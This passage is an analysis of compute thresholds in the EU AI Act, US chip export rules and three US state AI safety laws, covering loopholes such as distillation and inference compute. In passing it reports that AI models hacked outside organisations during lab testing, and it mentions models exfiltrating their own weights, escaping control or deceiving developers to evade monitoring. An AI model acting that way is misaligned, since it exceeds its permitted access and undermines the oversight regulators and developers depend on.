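BIS also made it harder to show that some chips fall below the older performance thresholds. It presumes that certain advanced chips need a licence if a factory makes them for a designer BIS has not approved. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the new rule narrows the ways factories and packaging companies can rebut that presumption.

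Exporters could apply the older thresholds by doing a simple calculation from a chip's data sheet, but the new one requires them to find out who rents the chips and who owns those customers. If a data centre will not provide enough information, BIS expects the exporter to resolve the matter before shipping.

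## The European Union's training-compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the abilities of the most advanced models. The developer of a model presumed to pose this risk takes on extra safety duties.

The training-compute threshold is a proxy for a model's ability. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were developing at the time.

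### Duties above the threshold

According to the law's text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have such capabilities.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That standard rises as the best models improve, but the training-compute threshold stays at 10²⁵ floating-point operations until the Commission changes it. The Commission must do so when necessary to keep up with better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

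Every provider of a general-purpose model (usually the company that develops it and offers it in the EU) must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Most providers must also keep technical documentation. A provider whose model is above the threshold must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattacks.

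Providers also have to tell the Commission about a model, often before it exists. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for providers to estimate a model's total compute before the main training run begins. If they expect to exceed 10²⁵, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. If not, they must keep counting throughout development, because later training could take the model over the threshold. Under OSHA's process safety standard, by contrast, a chemical plant does not have to tell the agency that it is covered.

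The guidelines do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### Rebuttal and designation

A provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It bears the burden of proving that its model does not match the most advanced ones, for example with actual or forecast benchmark results. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

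A provider cannot get a model out of the systemic-risk class by pointing to its safeguards. If a model can help with a cyberattack, filters that block such requests do not change its classification, though they count as part of the provider's work to reduce the risk. OSHA treats silica in much the same way, since an employer cannot become exempt from the silica standard by spraying water on the dust.

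The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria in *Annex XIII*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of training compute. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

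The Commission's power to designate models based on their capabilities makes the threshold less rigid than most of the workplace thresholds described earlier. Like the General Duty Clause, designation has no minimum quantity, but it depends on the Commission noticing the model. A provider whose model exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute has the extra duties from that moment, even if it fails to notify the Commission, whereas the provider of a designated model has them only from the day it learns of the decision.

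The law already covers a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, but this provision is hard to apply. When the Commission issued its guidelines, it had not yet specified the tests for such capabilities. A developer had to notify the Commission only if a model exceeded the compute threshold, was going to exceed it, or was a heavily modified version of a model already classed as posing systemic risk.

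### Which models are general-purpose

These rules apply only to general-purpose models. The Act describes such a model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which is too vague for a developer to check easily. The European Commission therefore added a second, much lower compute threshold. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or can generate images or video from text.

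The Commission chose 10²³ because that is the typical amount of compute used to train a model with about a billion parameters and a lot of training data. Its estimates for eight models of roughly that size ranged from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³.

Passing this threshold only suggests that a model is general-purpose. A speech transcription model trained with 10²⁴ operations is not general-purpose if it only does transcription well, and neither is a weather model, however much compute was used to train it. By the same reasoning, these rules would probably not cover a dangerous biological design tool that produces only protein sequences, and lowering the 10²⁵ threshold would not change that.

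### Counting the operations

The developer must count all the computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines give examples of what that includes:

| Counts towards 10²⁵ | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
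| Training an earlier model whose parameters the new one reuses | Training a stronger model whose outputs the new one learns from |
| Computation that directly updates the model's parameters | Failed experiments whose results the developer discards |

The aggregation rule counts all the computation used to generate private synthetic data, including data the developer discards. If a developer has a model write 100 practice answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. Otherwise, the developer could leave out most of the computation used to find good examples.

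The EU rule counts all operations equally, regardless of how many bits each number has, whereas the US export rules give less weight to 8-bit arithmetic.

The developer estimates the compute itself, and the estimate needs to be accurate only to within 30 per cent, in the developer's best judgement. If it reports 9 × 10²⁴ operations, the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10²⁵, so a developer could slightly exceed the threshold while honestly reporting that it had not. The developer must document its assumptions, which the Commission can then check.

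A training run is harder to verify when its developer has not declared it. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses the difficulty of verifying both declared and undeclared runs.

### Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3

The usual formula, 6 × parameters × training tokens, places two well-known models on opposite sides of the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

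6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is almost four times the threshold, so even a large error in the estimate would not change the result.

DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters, 671 billion, but it sends each token through only a few of its expert subnetworks. About 37 billion parameters do any arithmetic on a given token. DeepSeek trained it on about 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

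This is a third of the threshold. With all 671 billion parameters, the formula would give about 6 × 10²⁵, far above the threshold. The guidelines define the formula using total parameters, but provide it only for some "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token.

DeepSeek's hardware also suggests that the lower figure is right. At half its peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, the company's cluster of 2,048 H800 chips would take about 38 days to perform 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations and almost two years to perform 6 × 10²⁵.

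Both estimates leave out some of the compute the EU counts, such as that used for fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data. DeepSeek would have reached 10²⁵ only if those activities had used twice as much compute as the estimates include.

DeepSeek considered V3 state of the art when it published the model, even though V3 took less than a tenth of Llama's training compute. A company's opinion of its own product is not strong evidence, but the comparison shows why training compute can be a poor way to rank models.

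### Modified models and the one-third rule

The European Commission treats a company that further trains an existing model as the provider of a new model only if the further training uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, which for a systemic-risk model is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations.

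Llama was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and a third of that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵. A company could therefore train Llama for another 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations without becoming its provider under this test. A new model trained with that many operations would exceed the systemic-risk threshold.

The Commission chose a relative limit because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. With a fixed limit, a company that fine-tuned a large model would be more likely to become a provider than one that made the same change to a small model. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications at the time would reach a third of the original model's training compute, and said the rule was mainly meant for the future.

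Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest a much lower figure. They wrote before the guidelines and proposed it for the US executive order, which did not say whether fine-tuning counted. They start from a scaling law, an observed relationship between compute and performance. A model's test loss, which measures how badly it predicts new text, falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. They treat a 2 per cent fall in loss as the smallest improvement that researchers can reliably detect:

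extra compute needed = 0.98^(−1/0.15) − 1 ≈ 14.4 per cent

They round this up to 15 per cent. By the same formula, a third more compute lowers the loss by about 4 per cent.

Any such percentage is a rough guide, because the formula describes general training, and a small amount of well-chosen fine-tuning can improve a model much more than the formula predicts. Pistillo and Villalobos cite one technique that can greatly improve performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original compute. A company that used this technique to make a model better at cyberattacks would be far below both limits.

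The one-third rule can also leave a model with no responsible provider. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and an unrelated company adds 2.5 × 10²⁴, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10²⁵, above the systemic-risk threshold. The second company is not a provider under the test, because it added 31 per cent of the original compute, and the first company did not do the extra training. The Commission could still intervene, since the one-third figure is only an indication, but it is unclear whether either company would have to notify the Commission.

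### Open-source models

The Act exempts providers of some open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Those based outside the EU are also exempt from appointing a representative there. All of these providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, because releasing a model does not reveal what it was trained on.

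To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider must publish the model's parameters, architecture and instructions for use, and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model for free. A licence limited to research does not qualify, nor does one that requires extra permission once a product reaches a certain number of users.

The open-source exemption ends when a model enters the systemic-risk class. Llama 3.1 405B used too much training compute to qualify under any licence, while a model with DeepSeek-V3's compute could qualify. An open-source developer whose model goes just over 10²⁵ FLOP therefore loses the exemption and takes on the safety duties at the same time, so it faces a larger notch than a developer that keeps its model private.

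Because of the exemption, the Commission also receives less information about open models below the threshold. That makes it harder to find those that deserve designation, although outside researchers can download the models and test them.

### Distillation and other ways to save compute

If better training methods halved the compute needed each year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train today could be matched in two years by one trained with 10²⁵, the current threshold. The Commission can lower the threshold in response, but that would also bring in older, weaker models that took as much compute as the newer ones.

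Distillation is another way to save compute. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student can gain abilities that took the teacher far more training to acquire. Pistillo and Villalobos identified a gap in the AI Act, which did not mention this practice. The Commission's guidelines have since confirmed that the compute used to train the teacher does not count towards the student's total, though the compute used to generate private data with the teacher does.

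Suppose a teacher took 10²⁶ operations to train. It has a trillion parameters and writes a trillion tokens of practice text, at about two operations per parameter for each token. The student has 30 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens in all:

teacher's writing = 2 × 10¹² × 10¹² = 2 × 10²⁴

student's training = 6 × (30 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁴

The student's total is 3.8 × 10²⁴, well under the threshold. The teacher's 10²⁶ operations do not appear in it.

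Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar techniques can reduce the compute needed by up to tenfold. That looks high if the student model has to be as capable as the teacher model it learns from. Part of their evidence is that students can be ten times smaller, but smaller students are often weaker too. Other tenfold figures come from experiments with reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error. Their direct comparison of distilled and ordinary language models shows a saving of 60 per cent. Even a saving of that size would let a developer use 10²⁵ operations to match the performance of a model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵.

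They propose either to cover every student model whose teacher is above the threshold or to lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models. Covering every such student would close the gap, but it would also impose systemic-risk duties on a tiny model that had learned only to summarise emails. Testing the student would be a better way to decide, although slower than counting compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos also note that a developer could train a powerful teacher model, never release it and sell only the student. The guidelines partly address this by treating a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for a process essential to a product or service. But the Act excludes models used only for research and development before release, and a company could argue that its teacher is one of these.

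A developer can also enlarge a small trained model by adding new parameters, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate takes 20 to 76 per cent less compute than training the larger model from scratch. Under the guidelines, the developer must count the compute used to train the small model, so it cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the work into two stages, but the reduction still lowers the total it must count.

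Spreading one training run across several data centres does not reduce the compute that counts towards the threshold, though it could make an undeclared run harder to detect.

### Computation at the time of use

A model can often give better answers if it uses more computation on each one, for example by reasoning at greater length or by producing many attempts and selecting the best. This computation, known as inference, does not count towards the EU threshold once training is over.

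Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute per answer can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. On that estimate, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could perform like one trained with 10²⁶. In one coding test they cite, using a thousand times as much compute per answer improved performance more than a hundredfold increase in training compute would. They expect the gains to level off sooner outside mathematics and coding.

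They acknowledge that cost limits this approach. A company with millions of users can hardly afford to make every answer a thousand times more expensive. But a person looking for a single serious software vulnerability might be willing to pay that much, so high prices deter rare, dangerous uses less than everyday ones.

The gap matters more now that developers rely on reasoning models. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier, and lists the EU threshold among several that do not account for inference.

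Pistillo and Villalobos would convert unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. This would be difficult to apply because users often decide how much computation to use for an answer, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. The amount may also change long after the developer has notified the Commission or decided that it need not.

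The computation a developer uses to generate answers for training a model probably counts toward the threshold, since the guidelines include private synthetic data and discarded samples. Training a reasoning model can therefore use a large part of the 10²⁵ floating-point operations, even though the computation later used to serve customers does not count toward the threshold.

### Who would stay below on purpose

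Pistillo and Villalobos describe how developers could stay below a compute threshold, but they give no example of a developer that has done so. Nvidia's chips for China are much better evidence of avoidance.

A model may fall below 10²⁵ FLOP for reasons unrelated to European law, such as its developer having little money or wanting a product that was cheap to run. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 with a limited supply of chips, which explains its low compute.

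The developers of the largest models have little reason to train with less compute to get under the threshold. Meta would have had to cut Llama's training compute by almost three-quarters to reach 10²⁵. But a developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ would have to cut only about a tenth, which would raise test loss by about 1.6 per cent under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use. That developer could avoid the extra duties and still release almost the same model, with almost the same risks.

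Researchers would find it hard to detect decisions to stay below the threshold from the number of operations alone. The study of French firms drew on millions of tax records, whereas only a few dozen AI models have been anywhere near the EU threshold. An error margin of 30 per cent would also make any cluster just below the threshold harder to identify. A training plan reduced from 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations after the company's lawyers read the Act would be much stronger evidence.

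### The growing number of models above the threshold

While some capable models may escape the threshold, many less remarkable ones will exceed it. About 30 publicly available models had done so by April 2025, according to Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They forecast the total in later years:

| End of year | Median forecast | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 32–64 |
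| 2026 | 77 | 51–119 |
| 2027 | 117 | 76–201 |
| 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |

They first projected the world's total computation for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 40 per cent of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent after that. They then divided the training compute between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

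As a check, Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020–2023, and the true counts fell within the predicted ranges. This provides only limited support, because they had also used data from those years to build the forecast. In 2023, only four models exceeded 10²⁵.

The forecast also differs from the number of models that the EU will regulate, because it includes models that developers never offer in Europe and some image and video models that may not be general-purpose. However, its database leaves out less prominent models, so the medians are more likely to underestimate than overestimate the total number of models above 10²⁵.

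Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the largest training run. If it covered every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, their median forecast would stay at 14 to 16 new models a year. That would suit a regulator with a fixed number of staff, and it fits the Act's focus on the most advanced models. But it would release a model from the rules because a rival had trained a larger one, even if the released model could still help make a biological weapon.

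The right of rebuttal could achieve some of what raising the threshold would. By 2028, the developer of a model just over 10²⁵ may easily be able to show that the model is far from the most advanced. But the Commission would have to assess each developer's argument, whereas raising the threshold would settle all these cases at once.

### Compute as a first filter

Critics of compute thresholds mainly argue that compute is the wrong thing to measure and that thresholds encourage developers to game them. In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable to support a threshold. Many techniques that greatly improve a model add nothing to its training compute. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, objects that the EU threshold encourages developers to get below it without making their models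 less dangerous. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a paper by Cohere, an AI developer with its own interest in the rules, makes a similar point about gaming.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend training compute as an initial filter. Scaling laws link more training compute to lower loss, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable. A regulator can use training compute to decide which models to examine more closely, then use tests to decide what the developer must do. Pistillo and colleagues take a similar view. Ansari considers the measure incomplete but would still keep it as a first screen.

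*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, also supported compute as an imperfect measure for now, since developers already had to track it for other purposes. It asked for an alternative based on capabilities as well.

The defence is convincing for models above the threshold, because the developer of a harmless model can present evidence that it is harmless. The defence is weaker below the threshold, where the developer of a dangerous model has no reason to come forward and the Commission has to find the model before it can designate it. A filter of this kind works only if the regulator also examines some models below the threshold.

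The Act gives the Commission several sources of information for that purpose. The scientific panel can alert it to a model, and has 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Companies that build on a model can complain about its provider, and employees can use a confidential whistleblowing tool. These sources are more promising than a lower compute threshold for finding distilled models and models that become dangerous through heavy inference, because training compute reveals little about them.

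### Enforcement in 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models already on the market by then, including Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. (The separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI do not depend on training compute.)

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order a provider to fix or withdraw one, and impose fines. Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

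The office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

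Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. The duty to publish these summaries applies to general-purpose models both above and below the 10²⁵ threshold. Much of the office's early work therefore did not depend on the systemic-risk class.

The duties that do depend on the threshold soon became more prominent. Shortly before enforcement began, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, and OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described such incidents as the first test of the new powers. In November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents.

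Only providers of systemic-risk models have to report serious incidents under this part of the Act. The duty covers serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model, including a model copying its own parameters out of the developer's systems. If a distilled model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations broke into another company, its provider would ordinarily have no such duty unless the Commission had already designated it a systemic-risk model.

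## Compute and revenue thresholds in US state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a safety law for developers of advanced AI. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European Union's threshold, and impose heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### The origins of the 10²⁶ threshold

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's legislature used the same figure in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

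Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research had shown that models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most supporters of SB 1047 defended the threshold as a rough proxy for the generation of models that would follow GPT-4 and Claude 3.

Critics objected that the bill would cover many ordinary models as computation became cheaper. An amendment therefore limited coverage to models whose training compute also cost at least $100 million. In a committee analysis, the California State Assembly describes a version in which the developer would estimate this cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began.

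If a dollar rents 10¹⁸ operations, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million. If the price halves, the same run costs $50 million, and a developer can use up to 2 × 10²⁶ operations before the law applies. The cost test exempts models that have become cheap to train, but such a model may be just as dangerous as an expensive one was a few years earlier.

New York's RAISE Act originally had the same pair of tests, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul, when she signed the act in December 2025, complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". She and the legislature had already agreed on changes, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced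 the cost test with California's definitions.

### The three laws compared

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, was the model for the other two. The table draws on the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the amended RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
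|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
| Revenue threshold for heavier duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Affiliates' revenue counts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer's later fine-tuning counts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clause on distillation | None | None | None |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
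| Disclosure statement from large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit of large developers | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits in 2028 |

All three laws add the compute a developer later uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10²⁵ has crossed the threshold.

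The result may differ if another company does the fine-tuning. In California and New York, a "frontier developer" is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. If one company used 9 × 10²⁵ operations and an unrelated company added 2 × 10²⁵, neither seems to qualify, although the finished model took 1.1 × 10²⁶. Illinois defines the term more loosely, so it is unclear whether either company would qualify there. California's wording has the benefit of letting a small firm adapt someone else's very large model without taking on the original developer's duties.

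The laws do not mention distillation, so a small model trained on a large model's outputs can stay below the threshold. They also do not specify whether a developer must count failed training runs or the computation used to generate synthetic data, both of which the European Commission's guidelines cover.

### Duties above each threshold

Any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report contains information that would mostly appear on an ordinary product page: the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer.

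Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state and not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois prohibit them from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

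The duty to report incidents therefore has a harm threshold of its own. A developer's loss of control of a model counts as an incident if someone is injured or killed, or if the harm comes from a catastrophic risk. If a model broke into another company's computers but injured no one, the event would often fall outside the definition. It could still qualify if the model had deceived its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

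A "large frontier developer", which exceeds both thresholds, must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the company assesses catastrophic risks, decides whether to release a model, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. The company must summarise its risk assessments in each transparency report. It must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, usually every three months.

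The California State Assembly notes in an analysis of these requirements that California's law sets no particular standard for the disclosures. The developer chooses its own safety measures, but the state can fine it for not following the measures it has published.

Only large developers face these fines in California and New York. The maximum in California is $1 million per violation. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An earlier version of the Illinois bill set the same limits as New York. A smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report would break the law in California or New York, but neither act sets a fine for that violation.

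### What changes when both tests must be met

A law that applies only to developers that meet both a compute and a revenue threshold covers fewer developers than either threshold would alone. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and the revenue threshold spares a start-up that trains one large model most of the paperwork. But it gives the same relief to a frontier company with little revenue.

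The 2022 chip export rule also applied only to chips that met two tests, and Nvidia avoided it by lowering one of the two figures. A developer can likewise avoid all three state laws by staying at or below 10²⁶ operations. A developer that exceeds the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold still has the lighter duties, so lowering revenue removes only the heavier ones.

Few AI companies would turn away customers to keep their revenue below $500 million. California's maximum fine is only 0.2 per cent of that amount, and writing a framework probably also costs little compared with the lost sales. The revenue threshold is therefore much less likely to keep companies small than France's threshold of 50 employees.

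The revenue test can apply late because it uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. A company whose revenue grows from $200 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 does not become a large developer until January 2028, and it could release several new models in the meantime.

### Four kinds of developer

The figures in this table are invented, but they show how the thresholds sort different companies:

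| Developer | Largest model | Revenue last year | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | 5 × 10²⁶ | $20 billion | All |
| Well-funded laboratory with few sales | 3 × 10²⁶ | $20 million | Lighter set |
| Foreign maker of open-weight models | 4 × 10²⁵ | $3 billion | None |
| Subsidiary of a large company | 2 × 10²⁶ | $10 million, or $80 billion with its parent | All |

In every state, the large laboratory must publish a framework, summarise its risk assessments and report on internal use. In New York and Illinois, it must also file disclosure statements and contribute to the cost of administering the law. Illinois also requires it to hire an auditor.

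A laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors may still fall below the revenue threshold, because investment is not revenue. Such a laboratory must publish a transparency report only when it makes a frontier model available to others. If it uses the model only for its own research, it does not have to publish anything about the model or send the state risk assessments. It would still have to report a critical incident and, in California and Illinois, respect its employees' right to raise concerns. This looks like the most serious gap left by the revenue test, since a laboratory with no product may still run very capable models internally.

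An investor's revenue could move this laboratory into the large category. The laws add the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. The law firm Steptoe's note *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* suggests that affiliates could include major investors. The laws do not define control as a percentage. A company that owns 60 per cent of the laboratory would ordinarily control it, but it is less clear whether a company that owns 25 per cent and supplies most of its computing power would.

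The foreign company falls outside the American rules because of its model's compute, not its location. Its model used about as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the European threshold but below the American one. DeepSeek-V3's compute is one-thirtieth of the American threshold.

If the foreign company trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, it would have all the duties of a large developer. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states. Releasing a model's parameters for others to copy or modify also counts as deploying it. A state might still struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets in the United States.

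Open-weight developers also have less information about how people use their models. According to Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), if an unaffiliated company has modified the model involved in an incident, the original developer may explain in its report what it does not know.

The subsidiary is a large developer because the laws count its parent's revenue. A company cannot avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI laboratory in a separate firm with few sales. But the affiliate rule does not add up compute. If two subsidiaries each train a separate model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, neither is a frontier developer, however rich the parent is. (If they trained one model together, New York and Illinois could treat them as a single developer, because both laws define a "person" to include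 a group acting in concert.)

New York also exempts its accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI, along with Empire AI, a research consortium.

### The case for regulating the firm

Ball and Ramakrishnan would drop the model-based threshold and apply the rules to companies that, for example, spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. They compare this to the regulation of financial services and insurance, where US regulators often supervise whole companies because the risky products change quickly.

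Their main evidence is OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model released in September 2024, the same month as the veto of SB 1047. It was much better than other leading models at mathematics and coding. Observers disagree about whether SB 1047 would have covered o1. The bill almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many leading models at both.

The definition of training compute has also become harder to apply. When lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds, most experts thought pre-training used about 99 per cent of a model's training compute. By 2025, industry observers estimated that training after pre-training used 10 to 20 per cent, and they expected that share to grow. If future models keep learning while customers use them, a regulator will have to decide whether to count all that use as training.

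Automated research creates a harder problem. Suppose a model above the threshold discovers a better design, and its developer uses that design to train an equally capable model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. A compute threshold would not cover the new model, but a rule based on the company's spending would.

A firm-based rule could also cover activities not tied to any one model, such as protecting secret training methods or stopping employees from sabotaging safety systems. The state laws already do some of this, since their frameworks describe a company's procedures and California's whistleblower rules cover catastrophic risks from any general-purpose model a frontier developer makes, even one below the 10²⁶ threshold. The proposal would therefore mostly change which companies the laws cover.

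Spending is still a proxy, and companies could dispute how to measure it. Two developers might carry out identical training runs, one by renting chips for $100 million this year and the other by using chips it bought two years ago. A law that counted only this year's payments would treat them differently. A company could also move its spending to a supplier or a sister company, so the law would still need an affiliate rule.

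A spending threshold could also miss a small company that cheaply trained a dangerous model. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and require new legislation. Unlike the European Commission, none of the three states can designate a dangerous model below the compute threshold. Conversely, a spending threshold could cover a company that spends billions on self-driving cars or product recommendations without training a frontier model.

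Compute thresholds also had practical advantages when pre-training drove most progress. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could track the chips and energy that large training runs needed, and could roughly predict a model's abilities from its scale. Reasoning models make that prediction less reliable, but large training runs still need many chips.

Ball and Ramakrishnan make a stronger case against the revenue test than against using compute at all. A laboratory that spends $2 billion a year and earns $20 million can afford to write a safety framework. A state could keep the 10²⁶ compute threshold as one trigger for the heavier duties and add high AI spending as another. That would cover the well-funded laboratory and a high-spending maker of a powerful small model, but not a small company whose dangerous model was cheap to build.

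### Who checks the compute figure

None of the three laws expressly requires a developer to report how much computation it used. The developer estimates the figure and decides whether the law applies. If it concludes that its model took 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold, it need not tell anyone. A chemical plant likewise need not tell anyone when it concludes that it holds less than the threshold quantity.

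New York and Illinois will each publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, which will make some omissions easier to spot. California keeps no such list. The statements must name the company's owners and contacts, and the agencies may ask for more information, which could include training compute. In New York, a large developer that does not file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

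Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor the unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

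These audits test whether the developer has complied with its framework, transparency and other duties under the same section. An auditor might find that a large developer had wrongly left a model out of its transparency reports. But a company that claims to have no model above 10²⁶ never has to hire an auditor, so the audits cannot check such claims.

An employee could reveal a false claim, but the special whistleblower protections cover only staff responsible for managing critical safety risks. An engineer who knows how long a training run lasted might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

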